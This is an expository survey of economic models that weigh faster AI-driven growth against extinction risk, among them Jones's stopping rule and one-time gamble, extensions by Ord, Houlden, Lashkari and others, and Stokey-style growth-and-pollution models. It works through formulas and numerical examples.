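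Much more of this model is based on data. Ye and colleagues take AI's starting capital from investment records and the climate equations from DICE. They set AI's initial emissions at 220 million tonnes a year, within a published range of 38 to 330 million. Published studies guide their values for AI's modest effect on growth, while the faster growth path relies on an analogy with past industrial revolutions. They assume that by 2050 AI will achieve half of its potential to reduce climate damage. Their results depend much more on which growth path occurs than on how polluting AI is, so better emissions data would not resolve the largest uncertainty.

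Measurement also makes the externality easier to correct. Companies ignore most of the climate damage they cause, but a government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide without knowing why a company emitted it. Meng's tax depends on debt relative to skill, which people in the model cannot observe, so Meng suggests using the share of work done with AI instead. But that share would rise just as much when people use AI as a tutor and become more skilled as when they use it to avoid thinking.

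## How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

People can rebuild after a crisis caused by lost skill, unchecked work or a warmer climate, but not after extinction. A planner therefore has to weigh higher consumption if humanity survives against the chance that it does not. In a 2023 lecture that Markus Academy (2023) summarised, Jones said that AI and nuclear technology both carry an existential risk, but that AI also offers enormous benefits and its spread is harder to control. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* contains two models of the choice. In one, the planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI, and in the other, whether to accept a single gamble.

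### How long to run a dangerous AI

Survivors consume a constant amount c after the AI has run for T years, so with N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

One more year of AI changes this in two ways. It adds a chance δ of losing u(c), and it raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g·c·u′(c) to the well-being of the survivors. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

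δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c).

Dividing both sides by u′(c)c turns the loss into years of consumption, and gives Jones's stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life at the final level of consumption, c*, and the right side is the growth that AI brings per unit of hazard. When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until life becomes too valuable to risk. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

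The starting value of v comes from evidence about small risks. Economists commonly value an American life at about $10 million, meaning people would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live, $10 million is $250,000 a year, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If every dollar of consumption were equally valuable, v would be 1, but it is higher because the first dollars a person spends, on food and shelter, are worth far more than the last.

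With growth of 10% a year and a hazard of 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10. If today's consumption is set to 1, v under log utility is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.6.

| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
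| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in income per person. That rise is about as large as the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today, and American income per person has risen only about 18-fold since 1870. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 instead of the 1 that log utility implies, using the AI for 40 years would leave expected well-being 22% lower than never using it.

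If the hazard is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of life, so no planner in the table uses AI. They use it only if the hazard is below 1.67%. Near that point, small changes in the hazard greatly affect how long the planner with log utility runs the AI, from 40 years at 1% to about seven at 1.5% and none at 1.7%.

Making AI safer can increase the total risk this planner accepts, because the planner runs it for longer. With log utility, halving the hazard to 0.5% extends the best running time from 40 years to 140 and raises the total chance of extinction from 33% to 50%. As the hazard shrinks towards zero, the accepted chance of extinction approaches 63%. With γ at 2, the accepted chance never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the hazard, because extra consumption soon adds little to the planner's utility.

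The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that the discount rate drops out of the model and asked how general this was. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (Ord, 2024), he supposes that a technology multiplies well-being at every future date by k. The gamble is then worth taking if the chance of survival is above 1/k, whatever the pattern of discounting, population growth or later extinction risk, provided that the technology does not change them. A technology that made life ten times better would justify a 90% chance of extinction, which Ord finds disconcerting. But if the technology raises only consumption, Jones's calibration with γ = 2 implies a much lower limit. Well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so k is at most 7/6, and the largest acceptable risk is one in seven.

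### A single gamble on faster growth

The stopping rule compares AI-driven growth with no growth, and it depends on a yearly hazard that nobody knows. Jones's other model avoids both problems. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time chance p that everyone dies. The planner adopts AI if p is below a cutoff p*.

Total welfare per person alive at the start is

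U = ū/r − 1/((γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)), where r = ρ − b + m.

Here b is the birth rate, m is the yearly death rate, and r is an effective discount rate. Deaths raise r because fewer people are left to enjoy the future, and births lower it. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone already lived at the upper limit of well-being. The second is the shortfall from that limit, which faster growth makes smaller. The cutoff is

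p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1% each, so r is 2% and people live for 100 years on average. With γ at 2, the first term is 7/0.02, or 350. Raising growth from 2% to 10% reduces the shortfall from 25 to 8.3, which increases welfare from 325 to 341.7. The planner should therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for the faster growth.

Suppose AI makes consumption infinite on the first day, an extreme version of a singularity. The shortfall disappears and welfare rises to 350, but the cutoff rises only to 7.1%. This is half the largest acceptable risk in the timing model, which was one in seven, or 14.3%, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain without any risk.

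| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Utility is almost logarithmic when γ is 1.01. When γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite well-being, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

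### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. In the table, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Lower mortality accounts for most of that 29%, since the cutoff would still be about 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

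Extra consumption yields diminishing marginal utility, but extra years of life do not. Jones describes those years as "in the same units" as existential risk. Halving mortality lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the first term of welfare by a third, from 350 to 467. By Ord's rule, making the future a third more valuable justifies a 25% chance of losing it. The risk cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are therefore similar when mortality falls, although they differ greatly when it doesn't.

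It seems natural that a planner who cares more about the distant future would be more cautious. That is true if AI only raises consumption. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a future that counts for more. As r approaches zero, the cutoff does too. (With log utility and growth of 10%, the effect goes the other way. The same change raises the cutoff from about 36% to 60%, since the planner gives more weight to later generations who would be vastly richer.)

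If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The value of the future is 1 divided by this rate, or about 182 years of present well-being without AI and 2,000 years with it. A planner would accept a very large risk because AI would make the future 11 times as valuable.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that births continue at the same rate when deaths fall, so that the population grows faster forever. Jones gives a simpler example in which the number of births each year is fixed and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, and the cutoff is 50%. If births instead fell enough to keep population growth unchanged, r would not change. Longer lives would add nothing to welfare in this model, and the cutoff at γ = 2 would return to 4.9%. The jump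 to 25–30%, which looks like a result about health, therefore partly reflects a judgement about the value of additional people.

These cutoffs come from the November 2023 working paper. Jones revised the model before publishing it as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), so they are not the published figures. The revised model separates the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which the planner discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years makes each lifetime a third more valuable, and the cutoff is again about 25%. Every generation gains the same amount, so caring more about distant generations does not raise the cutoff to 91%. Longer lives still raise the acceptable risk in the revised model. In a May 2024 interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published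 by Stanford's SIEPR, where he is a fellow, Jones said that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

### Invented risks and uncertain ones

The timing model is so sensitive to Jones's invented hazards and growth rate that it cannot guide policy. He told SIEPR that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations. The one-time gamble is more useful because it gives a threshold that people can compare with their own estimate of the risk. In a later paper on how much to spend on AI safety, Jones reports that experts' average estimates of existential risk exceed 10%, depending on the question. With γ = 2, a 10% risk is too high to accept for growth alone, but well within the acceptable range if AI also halves mortality. At that level of risk, the decision depends mainly on whether AI would lengthen lives and how much the extra years should count.

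In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025), Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points to overconfidence and question framing as possible sources of bias in a survey behind such estimates, which covered 2,778 AI experts. He also asks whether a planner should rely on a single probability. People who dislike not knowing the odds may instead judge each choice by the worst probability they consider plausible.

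Suppose two planners with log utility have the same evidence and think hazards of 1% and 2% equally likely. They differ only in their attitude to uncertainty. The one who averages the two outcomes runs the AI for about seven and a half years. The one who plans for the worst case assumes a hazard of 2% and never switches it on.

Jones suspects that AI capable of transforming growth is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. If so, a planner should not combine an optimistic growth rate with a risk estimate for a less capable system.

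### The value of life beyond observed incomes

At today's consumption, a year of life is worth six years of consumption under both log utility and γ = 2. At 55 times today's consumption, it is worth 10 years of consumption under log utility and about 380 under γ = 2. No one has observed a society that rich, so the effect of γ on the answer comes almost entirely from extrapolation.

Lashkari argues that evidence from the incomes people do have points to lower values than Jones's. When income rises by 1%, the dollar value of a life rises by

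γ + 1/v percent.

With v at 6, log utility implies a rise of about 1.17%, and γ = 2 implies 2.17%. Lashkari cites studies that find 0.5% to 1%, which would put γ between about 0.3 and 0.8 and make the planner even more tolerant of risk than with log utility. At γ = 0.5, v falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, so the planner never reaches a point where it would stop. With growth of 10%, running AI for ever would raise expected welfare at any hazard below 5% a year, even though extinction would eventually be certain.

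This is a serious objection to treating γ = 2 as the obvious choice, but it does not make 0.5 convincing. At 0.5, a planner would accept almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of unimaginable wealth, which is a good reason to doubt the extrapolation. Other evidence suggests higher risk aversion than that. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony, in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), puts measured values at around 1.5, which would give a cutoff of about 10% for growth alone, twice the figure for γ = 2.

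The upper limit on well-being is also a questionable assumption when γ is above 1. No amount of money could buy antibiotics a thousand years ago, so the limit was lower then than it is today. Philip Trammell has suggested that new products may raise this limit, ū. If AI doubled it and nothing else could, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 54%. The acceptable risk would then depend more on what AI invents than on how much it produces.

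### Is extinction the same as everyone dying?

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the cutoffs.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show when the two risks differ. A selfish person discounts the future by the sum of the individual death rate and the extinction rate, and does not care how the total divides between them. Someone who cares about a whole family line discounts it by

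extinction rate + death rate − birth rate.

If births replace deaths, only the extinction rate is left. Someone who cares about their descendants would give up far more to prevent a 1% risk of extinction than to prevent the deaths of 1% of the population, because extinction leaves no children to carry on after their parents.

Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that a greater danger of extinction makes people less willing to invest in avoiding it, even if they care about their descendants. People put less weight on a future that is less likely to happen. With a constant family size and no other discounting, raising the extinction rate from 1% to 2% a year cuts the weight they put on well-being a century ahead from about 37% to 14%.

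Much then depends on whose welfare counts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive. They will all die eventually without AI, so a good chance of much longer lives often makes even a high risk of catastrophe worth accepting. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* argues for also counting the vast number of people, perhaps including digital ones, who might live in the distant future if humanity survives. The commenter thinks that leaving them out makes dangerous options look far too good.

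Counting more future people does not automatically favour caution, however, because AI might also increase their number. harsimony considers a case in which successful AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, with infinite consumption. The acceptable risk is 52% if welfare is the sum of everyone's well-being, 36% if it depends on the logarithm of population, and 8% in a version where additional people count for even less. The 8% figure is close to Jones's cutoff without longer lives. All these results assume the same economic prospects, so better growth forecasts would not be enough to determine the acceptable risk.

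### Rich and poor would choose differently

Since v rises with consumption, people with different incomes disagree about the same AI. The stopping rule gives the highest yearly hazard at which each person would want to switch on an AI that brings growth of 10%:

| Consumption relative to the American average | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
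| Double | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

With γ at 2, a hazard of 2% a year would be acceptable to someone with half the average consumption and far too high for someone with double. The same reasoning suggests that poor countries would accept more risk than rich ones, but it assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. People who share the danger but receive little of the growth would have less reason to accept the risk, however poor they are.

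Jones told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person and so take gambles that others would refuse. Founders and investors also receive more of the gains than most people do. Extinction would be an extreme externality of their choices, because nearly everyone killed would have had no part in making them.

### Waiting for a safer AI

Jones's planner can only accept the danger or forgo the benefits, but there may be a safer way to get them. Ord compares this to buying water. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle, but should not do so next to a shop that sells it for a dollar. Most people who worry about existential risk from AI want slower and more careful development, not a permanent ban. The number of years of delay that would be worth accepting for a given reduction in risk depends on the discount rate.

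Houlden (2024), in a commentary also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the timing model to include this option. He first adds growth of 2% a year whenever AI is not running, and lets the danger unfold over time. If AI brings growth of 10%, it then adds only 8 percentage points, and it endangers a future that would have been richer anyway. With almost logarithmic utility, that growth rate and a hazard of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, it falls from 4.5 years to zero at any discount rate below 7%. The adjustment matters much less when AI brings growth of 30%, because 2% is small by comparison.

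Houlden next considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming growth of 30% once AI is running. The pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. The gain can reach 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the delay in benefits outweighs the added safety, with losses of around 0.4%.

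The planner who fears risk least gains most from a pause because that planner would run the AI longest. In Jones's original version, with growth of 30% and a hazard of 1%, a planner with log utility runs AI for 80 years, and one with γ = 2 runs it for five. Cutting the hazard by a tenth raises the chance of surviving 80 years from 45% to 49%, but raises the chance of surviving five years by only half a percentage point.

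Six months is an arbitrary length, so Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause. The hazard falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. In his original results, the planner chose to pause only when risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, the planner pauses in some cases where the original table showed no pause.

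Working through the model by hand supports the correction. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 2%, growth of 30% with AI, and a hazard that falls by 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause lasts about 15 years. Compared with starting immediately, AI then runs for about six years instead of two and a half, and the total chance of extinction is 1.4% instead of 2.4%. Welfare rises by only about 1%, so the case for a long pause is fairly weak even under these favourable assumptions.

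The assumption most favourable to a pause is that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to do this without safety research. He leaves out the chance to learn during the pause whether the AI is dangerous, which would make waiting more valuable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests, for many of its cases, developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. It also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

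## Does the harm from risk grow faster than the benefit from consumption?

Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer. Some growth models also assume that each extra unit of risk does more harm than the one before. The models of extinction risk in the last section do not make this assumption, and the difference can change how much AI a planner would use.

### Multiplying by survival or subtracting harm

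In Jones's timing model, expected welfare is the probability of survival times utility. Harm is therefore proportional to the probability of extinction, so a 20% risk is twice as bad as a 10% risk. Each extra year of AI lowers the probability of survival by slightly less than the last, because extinction may already have happened. At a hazard of 1% a year, one more year lowers that probability by 0.0100 at the start and by 0.0067 after 40 years. The planner still becomes more cautious, but only because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption.

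Other models subtract harm from utility instead:

welfare = u(c) − D(a),

where the harm D rises at an increasing rate with AI intensity a. Here the last unit of AI does more harm than the first even if nobody gets any richer.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an amount a of AI raises the logarithm of consumption by 4a and causes harm of 2a². At a = 1, consumption is 55 times today's level, as it would be after 40 years of 10% growth. With log utility, more AI adds utility at a rate of 4 and harm at a rate of 4a, so the planner stops at a = 1. With γ = 2, more AI adds utility at a rate of only 4e^(−4a), so the planner stops when a is about 0.30 and consumption is 3.3 times today's level.

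If we model the same danger as an extinction probability of a²/3, the expected loss is again 2a² at today's utility of 6, but it grows with the utility people stand to lose.

| | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 2a² subtracted from utility | a = 1, consumption × 55 | a = 0.30, consumption × 3.3 |
| Extinction probability of a²/3 | a = 0.62, consumption × 12 | a = 0.28, consumption × 3.1 |

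The choice of structure changes final consumption by a factor of more than four with log utility, but hardly at all with γ = 2. When γ = 2, utility can never rise far above its present level, so people always have about the same amount to lose.

A planner may choose more AI when harm rises at an increasing rate than when it rises at a constant rate. If the harm were 2a instead of 2a², it would be just as large at a = 1, but the planner with γ = 2 would stop at a = 0.17 instead of 0.30, because 2a rises faster than 2a² when a is small.

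The additive model also leaves out how good it is to be alive. Adding a constant to utility doesn't change its results, whereas in the multiplicative model that constant, ū, strongly affects the answer. As a result, the conditions under which people become more cautious as they get richer differ between the two models. In the additive model, the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid a small fixed harm is proportional to c^(γ−1), which rises with income only if γ is above 1. In Jones's multiplicative model, the value of life rises relative to consumption even with log utility (γ = 1).

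### Growth and pollution

The best-known additive model is about pollution. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, used it to study whether stricter environmental rules must eventually stop growth. As Brock and Taylor (2004), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, present it, the planner chooses how dirty production should be, on a scale z from 0 to 1:

output = F·z, and pollution = F·zⁿ, with n above 1.

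F is potential output, which an economy gets only if it uses the dirtiest technique. Lowering z by 10% costs 10% of output but, with n = 3, removes 27% of pollution. Pollution X then does harm proportional to X^k, which the planner subtracts from the utility of consumption. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner adapted this pollution function to describe the hazard of extinction.)

While people are poor, the planner uses the dirtiest technique, and pollution rises in step with output. The planner switches to cleaner techniques once extra consumption is worth less than the harm that comes with it. Pollution then falls in the long run only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the value of extra consumption declines too slowly for people to accept an ever smaller share of what they could produce.

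If technology alone would make output per person grow at a rate g, the planner's best long-run growth rate is

g · P/(P + 1 + (γ−1)/k), where P = (1−α)(n−1),

and α is capital's share of income. With Stokey's parameter values, growth falls from 4% a year to about 1.6%.

Under this formula, growth is faster when harm rises more steeply with pollution. With g at 4%, α at 0.4, n at 3 and γ at 2, growth is 1.5% a year if harm is proportional to pollution (k = 1) and 1.8% if it rises with the square (k = 2). This is because pollution is falling along this path, and steeper harm fades faster as pollution falls. The slowdown comes from the cost of cleaning up and from the falling value of consumption. Even when γ is just above 1, growth is 2.2%, little more than half of what technology would allow.

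People sacrifice a growing share of potential output. With γ = 2 and k = 1, potential output grows by 3% a year and actual output by 1.5%, so the share that people receive falls by 78% over a century and eventually approaches zero.

Growth continues in this version because technology improves by itself. In another version, Stokey assumes that growth comes only from accumulating capital, as it would if machines replaced labour completely. Using ever cleaner techniques then lowers the return on capital until further investment is no longer worthwhile, and growth stops. Tightening safety rules could therefore stop rapid growth most easily when it comes from accumulating capital rather than from new ideas.

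### When safety gets cheaper

Stokey's model is weakest in its prediction that cleanup costs will take up most of output. Brock and Taylor report that pollution control has cost the United States at most 1–2% of GDP, even though many emissions fell sharply. In *The Green Solow model*, they add that this share showed little upward trend over much of the period.

They attribute the low cost to technical progress in cleaning up pollution. In their simplest model, this progress costs nothing. If output grows by 3% a year and emissions per unit of output fall by 4%, pollution falls by about 1% a year. A stricter policy then lowers the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

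In a second model, firms learn from one another's clean-up efforts, so cleaning up never gets harder for the economy as a whole. Each unit of output spent on it removes m units of pollution, and removing all pollution therefore takes a share 1/m of output. Brock and Taylor call this the Kindergarten rule, after the lesson that children should clean up their own mess. An economy that grows by accumulating capital can then grow for ever at the rate

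(A(1 − 1/m) − d − ρ)/γ,

where A is output per unit of capital, d is yearly wear and ρ is the discount rate. With A at 20%, d at 5%, ρ at 2% and γ at 2 (again made-up values), growth would be 6.5% a year if nobody cleaned up. Removing all pollution lowers it to 5.5% if m is 10 and to 1.5% if m is 2. If m is 1.5, growth is impossible. Pollution disappears in the long run without γ having to be above 1, because people do not have to make ever larger sacrifices.

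Brock and Taylor's estimates of how much pollution control actually slows growth are much smaller than Stokey's. If spending on it rises from 1% of output to just over 2% in 30 years, annual growth falls by 0.06 percentage points. A rise to almost 9% would lower annual growth by half a percentage point.

For AI, the answer depends largely on whether safety gets cheaper as fast as AI gets more powerful. The models of unchecked AI work suggest it may not, except where a program can test AI's answers.

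### When richer societies buy longer lives

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, finds a similar slowdown without subtracting any harm. In the simpler of his two models, which he compares to Russian roulette, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills everyone in that generation. Research is worth doing while the value of life, v(c), is below roughly g(1−π)/π.

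With g at 2% and π at 0.1%, that limit is about 20. If v is 6 today and γ is 2, research stops when consumption reaches about three times its present level. With log utility, research stops only after consumption has grown about a million-fold. With γ below 1, research that is worth the risk today stays worthwhile.

This model leaves out research that makes people safer. In Jones's fuller model, scientists and workers can produce either consumption goods or life-saving goods, such as vaccines and safer roads. If h is the amount of life-saving goods per person, the death rate is h^(−β), so a 1% increase in h lowers the death rate by about β%.

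The best division of effort depends on a race between two trends. As the economy grows, fewer deaths remain to prevent, but preventing each one becomes more valuable relative to consumption. If γ is above 1 + β, the rising value of life wins, and society should keep moving people into saving lives. Consumption then grows at only a fraction of the rate that would be possible:

(1 + β(1+Q))/(1 + (γ−1)(1+Q)),

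where Q is the possible growth rate divided by population growth. With β at 0.25, γ at 2 and Q at 1, the fraction is one half. Across the range of values that Jones considers plausible, it runs from 33% to 79%, with an average of 56%. If γ is below 1 + β, people should move the other way, and consumption grows as fast as it can.

In the roulette model, the danger comes from innovating, so the only way to be safe is to stop innovating. In the fuller model, growth never stops, because people can buy a lower death rate. Total GDP does not slow down in the long run, since it includes life-saving goods. A society that chose safety over consumption could therefore report the same long-run GDP growth as one that did not.

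The evidence suggests that β is small. American death rates fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007 while health spending rose by 4.1% a year, which would put β at 0.29 even if spending caused the whole decline. Any γ above about 1.3 would then favour saving lives. Research has shifted towards health, which accounted for about 7% of American research spending in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. In a group of rich countries, its share rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. However, much health care does not save lives, and insurance or public funding could explain part of the shift.

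The value of γ is as uncertain here as it was for extinction risk. Jones cites two studies that track the value of life over time and find that it rises about twice as fast as income, which is consistent with γ near 2. Jones also cites a comparison of many studies that points to a γ below 1.

### Several catastrophes at once

Harm can grow faster than the number of disasters even if people have no special dislike of large risks. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with γ = 2 and two periods, today and the future. Two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Measured against a future with no catastrophe, one of them lowers welfare by 1 unit and both together lower it by 3. The second does twice as much harm as the first because it strikes people who are already poorer. (With log utility,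 the two would do equal harm.)

This interaction makes it misleading to value catastrophes one at a time. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up 33% of their present and future consumption to prevent it. If a second threatened too, they would give up 40% to prevent either one but only 60% to prevent both, because paying to prevent the first leaves them less to spend on the second. If preventing each costs 35%, each project passes a cost–benefit test by itself, but the best policy is to prevent only one. Martin and Pindyck also construct a case with three catastrophes in which society should prevent the two lesser ones and leave the worst, even though it should prevent the worst if it could prevent only one.

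Pandemics and climate damage make each AI-related crisis more harmful to an economy, but paying to prevent those other dangers leaves less money for AI safety.

Extinction risks combine to less than their sum because humanity can die out only once. Two independent 10% chances of extinction make a total chance of 19%. If one of them is unavoidable, removing the other raises the chance of survival by 9 percentage points instead of 10. Other dangers therefore make it slightly less valuable to prevent extinction by AI, although they make it more valuable to prevent a recoverable AI crisis.

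### Should a planner fear shared risks more?

People might also dislike a danger more when it threatens everyone at once. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, explain why evolution could have produced this attitude. Suppose each individual is equally likely to have one or three offspring and then dies. If each individual's luck is independent, the average is two, and the population grows 1,024-fold in ten generations. If everyone has the same luck in each generation, five good and five bad generations multiply the population by only 243. Natural selection would favour individuals who avoid shared risks. If a shared risk could ever leave everyone without offspring, the population would eventually die out, however well it did in other generations.

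But the result depends on what counts as the safe alternative. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes model growth as continuous and let the growth rate itself vary. Having one or three offspring corresponds to a growth rate of 0 or 110% per generation. The average rate, 55%, multiplies the population by 1.73 per generation, or by 243 over ten generations, the same as under the shared risk. Shared risk therefore reduces growth if the safe alternative is the average number of offspring, but not if it is the average growth rate. Robatto and Szentes treat natural disasters, which cut the population suddenly, as a separate kind of risk, and an AI catastrophe would resemble those more closely than a run of bad years.

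In Robson and Samuelson's model, evolution favours people who seek shared income risks in youth and avoid them later in life. In Robson and Samuelson (2022), *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, people need a minimum level of consumption before they can have children, which can make their aversion to shared risk arbitrarily strong. These models may explain why people fear collective disasters, but they do not show that a planner should, since evolution favours the traits that leave the most descendants, whether or not those traits make lives go well.

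Lashkari's point about planning for the worst plausible risk gives another possible reason for extra caution. Suppose the best estimate of the risk is 4%·a, where a is AI intensity, but the highest plausible estimate is 4%·a + 8%·a². Doubling AI intensity from 0.5 to 1 raises the best estimate from 2% to 4% and the highest from 4% to 12%. A planner who prepares for the worst case would act as if harm rose faster than AI use. Better evidence could remove this reason for caution by narrowing the range.

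The case for plain expected utility is that it treats equal chances of dying equally. Suppose a planner instead measures harm by the square of the extinction probability. A certain 10% risk then scores 0.01, while a coin toss between no risk and a 20% risk scores 0.02 on average, although everyone has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. The planner would give up some consumption to replace the coin toss with the certain risk, even though this lowers nobody's chance of dying. And if 20 companies each add one percentage point to the risk, the squared measure assigns the last one 39 times as much harm as the first, although they add the same amount of risk.

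A planner can reject that measure and still believe that the probability of disaster rises faster than AI use, as it does in the example with a²/3. That is a claim about technology, which evidence could test. A planner can also be very cautious without a special aversion to large risks. Growiec and Prettner multiply utility by survival, as Jones does, and find that a planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If nobody could remove the risk completely, that planner might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour.

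## Does faster growth raise or lower the risk accumulated over time?

A planner who rejects a dangerous AI still faces existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so stopping growth still leaves some risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk of extinction for this reason, even when it makes the next few years more dangerous. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, Growiec and Prettner model an economy that AI controls, where faster growth brings extinction closer. Both papers let the hazard rise with technology or output. Their conclusions differ mainly because a planner in the first model gives up some gains from growth for safety, and nobody in the second does.

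### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level combines dangers, such as the ability to engineer a virus, with protections, such as vaccines. If technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level exactly once, so one can calculate cumulative risk, X, level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA.

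Here Ȧ is the amount by which technology advances each year, so 1/Ȧ is the time that each unit of progress takes. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the annual hazard at each level of technology. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year while technology doubles. The doubling takes 35 years at 2% growth, with a 16% chance of catastrophe, but only 17 years at 4% growth, with a chance of about 8%.

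If the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one, faster progress makes the hazard rise sooner, but it also makes the dangerous period end sooner. People living through the acceleration could easily think it was harmful, because they would see the hazard rise but could not yet see the earlier end.

All this helps only if cumulative risk is finite, since otherwise extinction is certain at any speed. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make it finite. If the hazard is inversely proportional to technology, and technology improves by the same absolute amount every year, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever. If technology instead grows by 2% a year, the hazard shrinks by 2% a year. In the earlier example, where the hazard starts at 1%, this leaves a 61% chance of surviving for ever. Growth of 4% would raise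 that chance to 78%.

Permanent stagnation is worse still in this model, because it keeps the hazard constant at a positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century. If such shocks kept recurring, one of those dangers would eventually end in catastrophe.

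A planner who discounts the future may not want to hurry. At a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year, extinction is certain in the end, but a planner with a discount rate of 2% a year still gets 95% of the value of a perfectly safe future. Suppose the only way to lasting safety carries a cumulative risk of 2, which gives a 14% chance of surviving. This planner would rather accept the permanent hazard unless life after reaching safety were about seven times as good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worries that risk may be low today while AI creates a very high peak ahead. A high peak does not reverse the result about eventual survival, but it matters a lot to anyone who cares mostly about the next hundred years.

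### Why the hazard could rise and then fall

Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer societies will pay more for safety. A planner chooses what fraction x of potential consumption people actually enjoy:

C = A·x.

The economy gives up the rest, either by spending it on safety or by banning production that is profitable but dangerous. The hazard is

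δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard, α is how fast the hazard rises with technology, and β is how strongly restraint reduces it. Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles too. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls to a half and the hazard halves. They can also split the gain, consuming 41% more at an unchanged hazard. People can consume more without raising the hazard only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, they could avoid extinction only by letting consumption fall to zero.

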